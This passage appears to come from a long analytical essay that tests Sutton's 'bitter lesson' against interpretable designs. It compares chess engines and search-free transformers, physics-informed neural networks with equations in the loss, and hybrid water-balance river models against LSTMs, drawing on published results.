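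Developers have since reintroduced human knowledge in a weaker form. In 2026, Stockfish 18 gave its network extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns while removing some redundant threat inputs. The developers choose which information is easy for the network to use, but the network learns in training how much a threat is worth. Each release gained up to about 45 Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of roughly 64%, although other improvements contributed.

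Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a large enough network could do without the search. They had Stockfish 16 grade every legal move in the positions from ten million human games, which produced about 15 billion grades. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the grades, and had each network play the move it rated highest. The results of a tournament between programs were as follows.

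| Player | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | no | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | no | 2418 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the grades | yes | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 |

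The largest transformer reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. Scale clearly helped, but the last doubling in size added only 40 points, and the network remained 412 points below the engine it was trained to imitate. Against Stockfish with 1.5 seconds to search, its expected score would be about 2.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to networks, because a model trained to imitate an engine is unlikely to surpass it, and engines that search also use more compute during the game.

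Newer networks without search are better, largely because their designers fitted them to chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) treats the 64 squares as the network's basic units and lets the links between squares adapt to the position, so that a rook's square can connect strongly to the squares the rook could reach. Its 191-million-parameter model scored 2466 on a scale that sets the older transformer at 2299, and used about a third as much compute per move. The two models learned from different data, so we can't credit the whole gain to the design. In a more controlled test on small networks, a network with adaptive links needed only about 60% of the compute to match one with a plain encoding of the board. The plain network's compute multiplier was therefore about 1.7 at that one scale.

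Even 2466 is far below the ratings of engines that search, as far as ratings from separate tournaments can be compared. Monroe and colleagues also put their network inside Leela's search, where it was more than 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network of similar size. Versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in the final of one knockout tournament and finished first in two other events. Stockfish's developers report that their engine still consistently finishes first in championships. Whichever of the two is stronger, the best engines in the world search explicitly.

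As premise 3 predicts for partly false knowledge, the handwritten evaluation helped for decades and then lost to a learned replacement. The search survived. It relies on the rules of chess, which are exactly true, and it turns extra compute into deeper analysis, which is why Sutton counts search among his general methods. It is also the most readable part of the engine. A person can print the line of play that led to a move and check it on a board, although nobody could read all of the 500 million positions a second that Stockfish examines on the fastest hardware. Premise 4 is therefore too broad, because a transparent structure survived scaling in chess, Sutton's first example.

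Chess programs still became less interpretable overall, because an opaque network replaced evaluation terms that a chess player could read. Networks can also do some of the searching themselves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that Leela's network looks ahead to future moves internally even when no search program is running. Researchers can't simply print the line of play when it is inside the network, so they have to recover it with post-hoc methods.

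### Sutton's later view, and a test on research papers

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton was still confident that search and learning, once called "weak methods" because they use no special knowledge, "have just totally won". He was much less sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson, though many people regard them as its greatest success. They use massive computation, he said, but they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and they can improve in this way only until the text on the internet runs out. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case where relying on human knowledge helped at first but was later surpassed.

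Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle rules this out, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because people become attached to it. Later he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

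Patel also asked what happens once AI systems do the research themselves. Sutton had accepted his reading of the essay, in which part of the case against hand-built structure is that expert labour grows much more slowly than compute. With millions of automated researchers, expert labour would grow along with compute, and careful design for each problem might become practical. Sutton was unpersuaded, and answered that AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge. That is a fair reply where the knowledge is flawed, but it doesn't address structure that is correct and laborious to build.

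In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) tried to test the lesson on published research. They had three language models score the titles and abstracts of about 200 papers a year from a leading computer vision conference, from 2005 to 2024, for agreement with Sutton's principles. Scores for learning over hand-engineering and for scalability rose, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not rise similarly. Papers more in line with the lesson tended to receive more citations, but the link was weak. The overall score explained 17% of the variation in citations in 2015, the highest figure for any year, and less than 10% in every year from 2018 on.

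The study used language models to judge from abstracts what researchers chose to work on and cite, with no human raters to check the models' judgments. It confirms that the field moved in the direction Sutton described, but abstracts can't show whether the methods researchers left behind had stopped improving.

### What the premises predict about scaling curves

Loss curves can answer it, because each premise makes a different prediction about them.

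| Premise | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute keeps getting cheaper | The curves keep their shape, and researchers move further along them | Training budgets stop growing |
| 2. General methods do not plateau | The unconstrained model's loss keeps falling towards the floor set by the task | Its loss levels off early, for example because data run out |
| 3. Built-in knowledge plateaus or obstructs | The constrained model leads at small scale, then loses its lead through a worse exponent or a higher floor | It keeps a lower offset or a better exponent at every scale measured |
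| 4. Transparent structure is built-in knowledge | Readable models show the same early lead and later defeat | Readable models follow a different pattern |

A constant gap between readable and unconstrained models would not support the conclusion that readable models fall behind as compute grows. The predictions also depend on the kind of structure built into the model. An approximate rule should raise the lowest error the model can reach. A preference for a readable form adds no facts that would give the model an early lead, though any restriction helps when data are scarce. Sutton's history gives no reason to expect one kind of penalty over another for this preference. A physical law that holds exactly should lower the error curve or make it fall faster, and the unconstrained model should never overtake, provided that training can make the network obey the law.

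## Physical equations in the training loss

Physics-informed neural networks include a physical law only as a soft constraint in the training loss, so they are a test of whether training can make a network obey the law. The idea dates from the 1990s and became popular after 2019, when Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis applied it to deep networks.

### How the equation enters the loss

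The temperature u of the metal rod from the earlier example obeys ∂u/∂t = κ·∂²u/∂x². The network takes a position x and a time t and returns a temperature u_θ(x, t), where θ stands for all its weights. Before training, this function is arbitrary, but it is smooth and defined at every position and time, so it has slopes and curvatures. Automatic differentiation calculates these derivatives exactly by tracking every step between input and output and applying the chain rule to each.

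These derivatives show how badly the guess breaks the law. The residual at a point is the difference between the two sides of the equation:

r(x, t) = ∂u_θ/∂t − κ·∂²u_θ/∂x²

Suppose κ is 1 cm² per second, roughly the value for copper. At some point on the rod, the network's function warms by 0.5 °C per second and has a curvature of 0.3 °C per cm². By the heat equation, the rod should warm by only 0.3 °C per second there, so the residual is 0.2. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

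L = (1/N)·Σ(u_θ(x_i, t_i) − u_i)² + λ·(1/M)·Σ r(x_j, t_j)²

The first sum runs over N known temperatures u_i, such as thermometer readings, the rod's initial temperatures and the temperatures at its ends. The second runs over M collocation points, the places and times at which training checks the equation. Collocation points require no measurements, so an engineer with five thermometers can use ten thousand collocation points, which is why the method appeals to people with little data.

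### Fitted constants and hidden temperatures

A person can read any constant in the equation that training estimates from the data, as with κ for the rod. *Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for real-world nonlinear dynamical systems* (Linka, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) fitted the world's daily COVID-19 cases in 2021 with the equation of a damped spring, x″ + c·x′ + k·(x − x₀) = 0. Along with the network's more than one thousand weights, training estimated the stiffness k at 374.6, which corresponds to a wave about every four months and matches the three waves of that year. After training on the first 225 days, the network followed the waves through the remaining 140, while a plain network predicted a flat line.

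That forecast is less impressive than it looks, because Linka and colleagues chose the spring equation to describe waves they had already seen that year. A fitted constant is only as meaningful as its equation, so the stiffness is readable but doesn't explain how people infect each other.

Some designs also put a physical quantity inside the network. *Physics Informed Neural Networks for Control Oriented Thermal Modeling of Buildings* (Gokhale, Claessens and Develder, 2021) presents two networks that predict room temperature and estimate the temperature of the walls and furniture, which is hard to measure. One network computes the room temperature from this hidden temperature, while the other produces the hidden temperature only as a side output. The average errors below come from a simulated house, where the true hidden temperature was available for checking.

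| Network | Room temperature | Walls and furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.209 °C | 1.413 °C |
| Hidden temperature on the path | 0.226 °C | 0.436 °C |
| Hidden temperature as a side output | 0.197 °C | 0.385 °C |

The penalty made the hidden temperature meaningful in both designs. The design that uses the hidden temperature was about 8% less accurate on room temperature than the plain network, but a difference of 0.017 °C in one simulated house is weak evidence that such designs are less accurate in general.

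### What happens as data grow

Gokhale and colleagues then used real half-hourly measurements from a cold store. They chose the network sizes and training settings with λ at zero, which if anything favoured the plain network, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. To predict twelve hours ahead, each network used its own output as its next input for 24 steps. With 15 to 45 days of training data, the physics-informed networks' error was at least 15% lower than the plain network's. The gap shrank quickly with more data, and beyond about 90 days all three networks performed similarly.

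At three hours ahead, the side-output design only matched the plain network, and the design with the hidden temperature on the path did worse. The equation probably helps more over long horizons because small errors build up when a network repeatedly uses its own predictions as input.

The test covered only five days in one building, and the equation left out sunlight and heat from equipment. An approximate equation should eventually hurt performance, but the data ended at 120 days, too early to show whether the plain network would do better.

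Ayensa-Jiménez, Doweidar and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of State Functions by Physically-Guided Neural Networks with Physically-Meaningful Internal Layers*, found a similar pattern with a law that was exactly true. Their network predicts how much pressure a fluid loses in a pipe that widens partway along. Internal units represent the fluid's speed in each part of the pipe, and a penalty discourages speeds that differ from the flow rate divided by that part's cross-section. The penalty made training faster with two training samples, with ten, and with the largest set, which the paper gives as 50 samples in one place and 100 in another. It made the final predictions more accurate only with ten.

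Although the law is exact, it brought no lasting gain in accuracy because it relates the flow rate to the speed, and the network still had to learn from data how speed determines the loss of pressure. The law did make the network's internal units more readable. In a related test, the internal unit for the speed in the first part of the pipe was off by about 6% with the penalty and by 140% without it. The two networks predicted pressure about equally well, so making the units readable did not reduce accuracy, at least in this small artificial problem.

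### When data and equation disagree

A soft constraint produces a compromise wherever the data contradict the equation. To see how, reduce the problem to a single number u. The data give the value a and the equation gives b, so training minimises (u − a)² + λ·(u − b)². The minimum is at

u = (a + λb)/(1 + λ)

If a is 10, b is 12 and λ is 1, training settles on 11. More readings with the same bias don't change this result, because the loss averages them. A larger λ reduces the error if the equation is right and the data are biased, but increases it if the equation is wrong. The modeller can lower λ as trustworthy data accumulate, so the error from a false soft constraint need not be permanent. A false hard constraint can't be relaxed in this way.

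Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, measured how low a network's error can go when its training data are biased. They used Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, with an added source term that gave it a known exact solution. They trained the same network on values from simulations with coarser and finer grids, each time using four data values, one exact boundary value and 1,000 collocation points. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each simulation and each trained network against the exact solution.

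| Source of the four values | Error of the simulation | Error of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 81 points | 0.28 | 0.097 |
| Grid with 641 points | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| Grid with 7,121 points | 0.0000035 | 0.0000053 |
| Exact solution | none | 0.0000066 |

The equation cut the error of the coarsest data to about a third, so it corrected some of the bias. But the network's error was still about 18,000 times as large as with the finest data, even though the equation in its loss was exactly true. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues call this limit a consistency barrier. With the finest grid, the barrier no longer mattered, and the remaining error came from the network and its training.

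Ayensa-Jiménez and colleagues tested the opposite case, a wrong equation with correct data, in the pipe study. They generated the data with one engineering formula for pressure loss, then built either that formula or a different one into the network. With the right formula, the error nearly vanished, even at flow rates outside the training range. With the wrong one, the network underestimated the pressure loss in the first part of the pipe by 37%, compared with about 5% for a network with no pressure formula.

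### Hard training and terms that do not pay

Even when the data and the equation agree, training may fail to find the solution. In 2021, Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed this with the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0, under which a shape travels at speed β without changing. The network found the solution at low speeds but settled on a wrong one at higher speeds, although it was large enough to represent the right one. It failed because the penalty made the loss very hard to minimise. Starting training at a low speed and raising it in steps lowered the error by as much as one to two orders of magnitude.

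Researchers have since developed better training methods. Some methods train the network on early times before later ones, because an early error carries into later times. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues let training choose the weights of the loss terms. Each term L_i enters as L_i/(2σ_i²) + log σ_i, where σ_i is a number that training adjusts. Raising σ_i reduces the term's weight but increases log σ_i, so training cannot switch a term off for free. In their tests, this matched or slightly beat the best trade-offs they had found by trying fixed weights. They also switched partway through training from ordinary gradient descent to a method that estimates the curvature of the loss, which lowered the error further when the data were good.

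An extra equation can also add more computation than its benefit justifies. Martin and Schaub (2023) describe the third generation of a network that models gravity around asteroids so that a spacecraft can plan its path. The network outputs the gravitational potential U, and automatic differentiation turns it into an acceleration, −∇U, which training compares with the data. The second generation had an additional penalty for breaking Laplace's equation, ∇²U = 0, which holds in the empty space around the asteroid. That penalty helped with noisy data but required second derivatives, which are slow to compute.

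Martin and Schaub tested whether the improved network still needed the physics penalty. They added 10% noise to the accelerations and trained networks with 227 and 30,339 parameters on 512 to 32,768 samples, with and without the penalty. The penalty helped too little to justify the extra training time, so they advise leaving it out.

Without the penalty, the architecture still enforces a hard physical constraint by deriving acceleration from a potential, whatever the weights are. The third generation also blends into a simple known formula for gravity at distances beyond the training data. These built-in equations kept the network accurate at those distances, which the penalty had not done. The large second-generation network diverged there, while the third-generation network had an average error of 1.3% after training on 50,000 exact samples.

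### Weak baselines

Claims that machine learning beats older methods on physical equations need particular care. In a 2024 systematic review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 articles in which researchers claimed to outperform a standard numerical method on an equation related to fluids. In 60 of them (79%), the researchers compared against a weak baseline, such as a slow solver when a faster one was available, or a solver running at much higher accuracy than the network achieved. They also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

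The review covers machine learning in general, including networks with no equation in the loss. But it bears directly on interpretability because the standard numerical method is readable, dividing space into a grid and applying the equation explicitly at every step. An engineer who already knows the equation therefore has to compare a physics-informed network with this more transparent method as well as with a plain network.

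The gravity study has both kinds of baseline. The plain network had errors above 100% at every altitude tested, even with 50,000 samples. Such networks can do better, since Martin and Schaub list an earlier one that reached 0.35% with 800,000 samples, and they acknowledge that other training settings might work better. The older method, which represents an asteroid as a collection of point masses and adds up their pull, was a much stronger baseline. The table compares the large versions of both models, with about 30,000 parameters each, by their average error on three planes through the asteroid.

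| Training data | Physics-informed network | Point masses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 exact samples | 1.6% | 0.82% |
| 50,000 exact samples | 0.013% | 0.012% |
| 500 samples with 10% noise | 6.2% | diverged |
| 50,000 samples with 10% noise | 3.4% | 1.3% |

The network's advantages were clearest with scarce, noisy data and close to the surface, where its error was lower under all four conditions. Elsewhere, a sum of point masses did as well or better. But Martin and Schaub allowed some of the masses to be negative, because requiring positive ones often makes the model much less accurate. No asteroid contains negative mass, so a person could read every number in the point-mass model without learning what was inside the asteroid.

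### Problems with no data

The best case for putting an equation in the loss is a problem with no data. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations of fluid flow can produce a singularity, a point where a quantity such as the velocity gradient becomes infinite in a finite time. An unstable singularity forms only from perfectly tuned starting conditions. Even rounding errors push an ordinary simulation away from it, so nobody can record examples for a network to learn from.

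*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, finds singularities without simulating the flow through time. Many singularities are self-similar: the flow keeps the same shape while it shrinks and speeds up. Rescaling space and time holds the shape still, which leaves an equation for the shape and one unknown number, the rate at which it shrinks. A network outputs the shape, and training minimises the equation's residual while searching for the rate. The paper reports new families of unstable singularities in the equations for flow through porous rock and for frictionless flow next to a wall. For some of them, almost all the remaining error came from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

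A plain network can't compete here because it would have nothing to train on. More compute doesn't make the equation redundant either, because the extra compute only helps satisfy the equation more precisely. The precision came largely from Gauss–Newton optimisation, which uses the curvature of the loss, and from architectures fitted to the mathematics. A sequel, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), reweights the residual to keep the steepest parts of the solution from dominating training, and reaches similar precision for more unstable cases.

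The networks in this work are as opaque as any others, but that matters less than usual because anyone can put the proposed shape into the equation and check how small the residual is. If it is small enough, mathematicians can try to prove, with a computer's help, that an exact solution lies nearby. The shrinking rate is also readable, and the researchers found a simple formula that relates it to the degree of instability.

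The search may not need neural networks. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026) uses adaptive numerical grids on the same kind of problem. The answer would still come from the equation, but the grids would replace the neural network, which is the opaque part of the method.

A general-purpose AI system has gone further than the networks on the most famous of these problems. Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) explained in January that the networks had found candidate singularities only in simpler versions of it. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof that solutions to the full equations for a fluid with friction can form a singularity when the fluid starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force.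 According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once for about 88 hours.

The agents' success resembles Sutton's pattern of a general method with enormous compute overtaking a specialised one, although the agents produced a proof and the specialised networks produce numerical solutions. Numerical work still has a role in the proofs. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on singularities that form without any outside force. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper depends on a numerical calculation they had not yet released.

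### Learning physics from simulations alone

Large models at the other extreme learn physics from huge collections of simulations, with no equation in the loss. Poseidon (Herde et al., 2024) was trained on simulated fluid flows and then adapted to 15 other tasks, some involving physics absent from its original training. It needed fewer examples of each new task than networks trained from scratch, and its accuracy improved with both model size and data. Walrus, a 2025 model with 1.3 billion parameters, learned from 19 kinds of simulation, including plasmas and exploding stars. Training compares each predicted state with the simulated one, and neither model has a part designed for people to interpret.

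As with self-play in chess, a simulator can generate as many examples as anyone will pay for. People wrote the equations into the simulator, so the network learns the physics from the data instead of the loss. The success of networks trained this way shows that a network can learn much of the physics without a penalty for violating the equations. Showing that a penalty would make these networks worse would require training the same model at the same scale with and without one.

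A network trained only on simulations also learns their errors. If it perfectly imitated the 81-point simulation of Burgers' equation, it would have an error of 0.28, almost three times that of the network with the equation in its loss. Finer grids reduce this error but require more compute for each training example. Ordinary simulations will not produce examples of an unstable singularity, however many are run.

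## Water-balance equations inside river models

River models can enforce conservation of mass through their architecture instead of the training loss, so no choice of weights can create or destroy water. In the hybrid river model from the first section, a network supplies the parameters and explicit equations perform the remaining calculations. Hydrologists have compared such hybrids with opaque networks on hundreds of rivers, so we have a fairly good idea of how much accuracy a model loses by using explicit equations.

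### From rain to river flow

The equations usually come from a bucket model, which experts traditionally design by hand (review: *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology*, 2025). *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a Swedish bucket model called HBV, which has five stores: the snowpack, meltwater held in the snow, soil water, and an upper and a lower store underground.

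Each day the model takes in precipitation, temperature and the amount of water that could evaporate. Snow melts in proportion to how far the temperature is above a threshold. The share of rain and meltwater that passes through the soil depends on how full the soil already is:

share = (S/S_max)^β

Here S is the water in the soil, S_max is the most the soil can hold, and β sets how sharply the share rises as the soil fills. Suppose the soil can hold 200 mm and β is 2. If it holds 100 mm, the share is 0.25, so 5 mm of a 20 mm rainfall goes to the upper store. If it holds 160 mm, the share is 0.64 and 12.8 mm goes there. The upper store releases a fixed fraction of its water to the river each day, plus a faster flow once it fills past a threshold. It also leaks into the lower store, which drains slowly.

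Hydrologists normally calibrate β and the other parameters, adjusting them for each river until the predictions fit the measurements. In the hybrid, a network computes them from the weather and 35 traits of the catchment (the land that drains into the river), such as its slope, soil and vegetation. The correct values of β are unknown, so the network learns only from errors in the predicted river flow. If the model underestimates a peak, automatic differentiation traces the error back through the stores to β, and from β to the network's weights. All the rivers share one network, so training on a flood in one river also improves the parameters for similar catchments.

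The model uses its stores and flows to compute its prediction, and people can also use them for other purposes. In *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, Ji, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a similar hybrid on 4,746 catchments around the world. They then used its internal flows to estimate the share of rain that evaporates and the share of each river that comes from groundwater, which a network trained only to predict river flow does not output. In some regions these shares shifted by up to about 20% over twenty years.

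### The opaque rival and the usual score

The main rival is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes the weather record one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory consists of cells, and each cell's value c changes as

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t

where f_t is the share of the old value to keep, g_t is new information, and i_t is how much of it to add. The network computes all three from the latest weather and its own previous output. The formula resembles a store that drains and refills, and some cells do learn to track snow. But a cell doesn't hold millimetres of water, and nothing makes the amount that leaves match the amount that entered.

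Hydrologists usually score both kinds of model by their Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_model − Q_observed)² / Σ(Q_observed − Q_mean)²

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the river's mean flow every day. A score of 0.75 means the mean squared error is a quarter of the variance in the river's flow. Studies generally report the median score over all their rivers.

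In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) trained one LSTM on nine years of daily data from 531 US catchments. On the 447 catchments that all the competing models covered, it scored 0.731. The best conventional model, a set of 100 versions of HBV calibrated separately for each river, scored 0.676. Calibrating two conventional models on all the rivers together, instead of on each river separately, lowered their scores from 0.67 to 0.53 and from 0.55 to 0.31.

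Pooling data from many rivers therefore made the conventional models perform worse. The LSTM depended on pooling, and Kratzert and colleagues mention that an LSTM is often hard to train reliably on one river, even with decades of measurements. A hydrologist with a short record for one river can still use data from other rivers, and in 2019 the opaque LSTM made far better use of that data than the conventional models did.

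### How the gap closed

The hybrid can also learn from other rivers, because its network learns how catchment traits relate to parameters across all catchments together. With HBV's equations unchanged, Feng and colleagues' hybrid still had a median score of only 0.628, against 0.72 for an LSTM. Changing the structure raised the hybrid's score to 0.694, and letting two parameters vary from day to day raised it to 0.715. With a different set of weather data, the hybrid's median was 0.732 on 671 catchments and the LSTM's was 0.748. Based on these last two medians, the hybrid's squared error was about 6% higher.

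Some of this improvement came with a loss of readability. Xia (2026) points out in *From hydrological laws to catchment models* that the hybrid runs sixteen copies of HBV side by side and averages them, and that most of the gain comes from this mixture. The model's figure for soil water is therefore an average over sixteen different simulated soils.

*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) extended the hybrid to hourly predictions. On 492 US catchments, the hybrid scored 0.710, against 0.726 and 0.716 for two LSTMs. On a wider set of 2,831 gauges, it scored 0.683, while the National Water Model, the US government's conventional system, scored 0.461. An operational system built on LSTMs scored 0.359 on the wider set, far below what research LSTMs achieve, so the national comparison is better evidence about the old equations than about opaque networks.

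Xia did the opposite and removed the daily network. The resulting model has eleven water stores, three variables that track conditions such as plant activity, and 35 parameters per catchment. A network still computes the parameters from catchment traits, but they don't change with the weather. Xia trained this model, two LSTMs, and a version of Feng and colleagues' hybrid on the same years and the same three weather variables. The scores below are for years that none of the models had trained on.

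| Catchments | Readable model | Hybrid | LSTM | LSTM variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
| 593 in the US | 0.765 | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

This is close to a matched comparison, but an LSTM can use extra inputs, such as sunshine and humidity, that the readable model has no equations for. Xia also refined the readable model through many rounds but used fairly standard LSTMs. This uneven tuning is less of a concern for the Australian result, because Xia fixed the readable model's structure before looking at any Australian data.

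When each model is trained three times and its predictions are averaged, the LSTM regains a small lead over the readable model, of 0.010 to 0.012 on all three continents. Averaging helps the LSTM more because its runs vary more. In Britain and the US, the readable model's runs had only about a quarter of the LSTM's spread. This fits the usual account, in which a good constraint lowers estimation error without adding much approximation error. Wang and Gupta (2024) argue in *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* that a structural constraint can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, so the accuracy of a well-trained generic network should be roughly the upper limit.

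The readable models caught up through better design rather than more data, since the US studies from 2019 to 2026 all drew on the same collection of 671 catchments. None of the studies fitted an error curve over several amounts of data, so they don't show whether the scaling exponents differ between readable models and the others. They do rule out a large permanent accuracy penalty for readable equations at the amount of data hydrologists have.

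Xia's method also bears on Patel's question to Sutton about whether careful design would take little effort with automated researchers. AI agents looked for systematic errors in a simpler model, derived a new equation from a process described in the literature, and tested it within hours. Xia guided the search and often redirected the agents, so the work was not fully automated. But the agents reduced the expert labour needed, which helped a hand-built structure catch up with a general method.

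### When the network overrides the equations

A hybrid model can score well even when its stores no longer represent physical ones. Feng and colleagues warned that if too many parameters vary daily, the whole system may become a variant of the LSTM. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, using 669 British catchments. They let an LSTM set every parameter of a bucket model each day. Then they replaced it with a single bucket, and finally with a deliberately absurd model in which water passes through the slow groundwater store before it reaches the soil.

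| Equations | NSE with fixed parameters | NSE with an LSTM setting them daily | Match with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bucket model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The LSTM without any buckets scored 0.87. Even the absurd model predicted river flow better when an LSTM set its parameters than the sensible model did with fixed parameters, so a hybrid's high score is not evidence that its equations are right.

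The last column gives the correlation between the model's soil store and an independent estimate of soil moisture, which none of the models had trained on. A correlation of 0.86 is weak evidence that the store represents soil moisture, because the absurd model reached 0.85. Soil moisture mostly follows rain and evaporation, which every model receives as input, so this is an easy test to pass. Earlier researchers fitted a simple post-hoc probe to the cells of an ordinary LSTM, and it reached 0.90. The hybrid's advantage is that researchers can read its store without fitting a probe.

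Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also plotted the daily parameters for two rivers. For one, the parameters rose and fell with the seasons, as a hydrologist might expect. For the other, where the LSTM had raised the score from 0.73 to 0.90, most of them fluctuated rapidly. The researchers think the LSTM was compensating for processes missing from the equations. They conclude that the learned part "partially" compromises the equations' physical meaning.

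All three of their hybrids conserved water exactly, even where the labels had become misleading. The labels are less trustworthy when the network has more freedom to change parameters from day to day. It controlled every parameter daily in this experiment, but only two in the version Feng and colleagues recommend, and none in Xia's model. For someone who wants to interpret the stores, a model with less daily freedom is the better choice, even if it scores 0.02 lower.

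### When the measured water does not add up

Requiring a model to conserve water did some harm in Britain, although the constraint is exactly true and, by the argument about true constraints, should do no lasting harm. The full hybrid had a negative score on 44 catchments, meaning it did worse than the river's mean flow, while the LSTM had a negative score on only three. The stand-alone bucket model also did worst on 37 of the 44, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect that the input data are at fault. If rain gauges miss a fifth of the rain in a valley, a model that conserves water cannot add the missing water, but an LSTM can learn to predict more flow than the recorded rain would allow.

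Water also crosses catchment boundaries underground. Costa Beck, an English stream fed by springs, carries more water than falls on its catchment. Xia's model scored −4.2 there without equations for exchange with the surrounding land, and 0.33 with them. The law of conservation still holds at Costa Beck, but applying it to incomplete measurements, such as local rain alone, can make it a slightly false constraint.

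Mass-conserving networks separate the effect of this law from that of named stores. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*, build their models from units that obey

X_(t+1) = X_t + U_t − O_t − L_t

where X is the stored water, U is what enters, O is the outflow to the river, and L is the loss, for example to evaporation. Training can change how much water leaves by each route, but the total always balances. Trained separately on each of 513 US catchments, small models of this kind performed comparably to LSTMs. There is also a mass-conserving LSTM, which keeps the general architecture but makes its cells hold and pass on water. Xia cites a 2021 study by Hoedt and colleagues in which it came within 0.02 of the ordinary LSTM. Conserving water seems to cost little on average, and it doesn't bring much either.

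### Rare floods

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model predicts floods, because floods take up only a few hours of a ten-year record. Yang and colleagues added an equation to their hybrid model for rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it, and made the model release stored water faster. The median score barely changed, from 0.706 to 0.710, but the errors in flood peaks fell in every class of flood, from common to very rare.

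For floods rarer than once in 100 years, one of the LSTMs missed the peak height by 59.4%. The hybrid's error was 34% lower, or about 39%, and its median timing error was 3 hours instead of 5.5. Nationally, the hybrid also captured 33% more of the floods rarer than once in 50 years than the government's model did. A flood counted as captured if its predicted peak was within 20% of the true height and within three hours of the true time.

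A plausible mechanism is the upper limit on the flow a trained LSTM can predict, however much rain falls. The limit exists because the LSTM passes each cell's value through a function that levels off at −1 and 1, then adds up the results with weights that are fixed after training. A bucket model has no such limit, because each extra millimetre in its upper store adds the same amount to the outflow.

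The comparison behind the 34% figure is weaker than it appears. Yang and colleagues built the hybrid themselves but took the LSTMs' predictions from other teams, who had used different weather data. The hybrid also divides the 492 catchments into 27,177 small units, each with its own rainfall, whereas the LSTMs use one average per catchment. More detailed rainfall data could improve the predicted flood peaks even without the water balance. The sample is also small. In ten years, 492 rivers should produce only about fifty floods this rare, and a single storm can cause several of them.

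Earlier, in 2022, Frame and colleagues found that enforcing the water balance made an LSTM less accurate on extreme events. Both the ordinary and the mass-conserving LSTM were still more accurate than two conventional models, even when the training data contained no such extremes. The researchers argued that a constraint, physical or not, is useful only if it helps training find a better solution. Their result doesn't contradict the one from Yang and colleagues, since a mass-conserving LSTM has no equations for soil or groundwater, but it suggests that conservation alone doesn't explain why the hybrid is better at floods.

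*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) may be the most useful evidence, because its authors include two developers of the LSTM approach, Kratzert and Klotz, and researchers who had doubted the value of hybrids a year earlier. The hybrid and the LSTM performed similarly in most cases. In the most extreme ones, the hybrid had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks. The hybrid's advantage in rare floods is therefore probably real but smaller than 34%.

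### Dry years, unmeasured rivers and warmer springs

The advantage does not hold in every kind of unfamiliar condition. Xia scored the Australian models separately on the quarter of years with the least rainfall in each catchment.

| Model | NSE in dry years | Predicted flow as a multiple of the observed flow |
|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.03 | 2.49 |
| Hybrid | 0.40 | 1.51 |
| Xia's readable model | 0.45 | 1.17 |
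| LSTM | 0.52 | 1.07 |

The LSTM did best, and the conventional equations predicted more than twice as much water as the rivers carried. By definition, one year in four is this dry, so this is a much milder test than a hundred-year flood would be.

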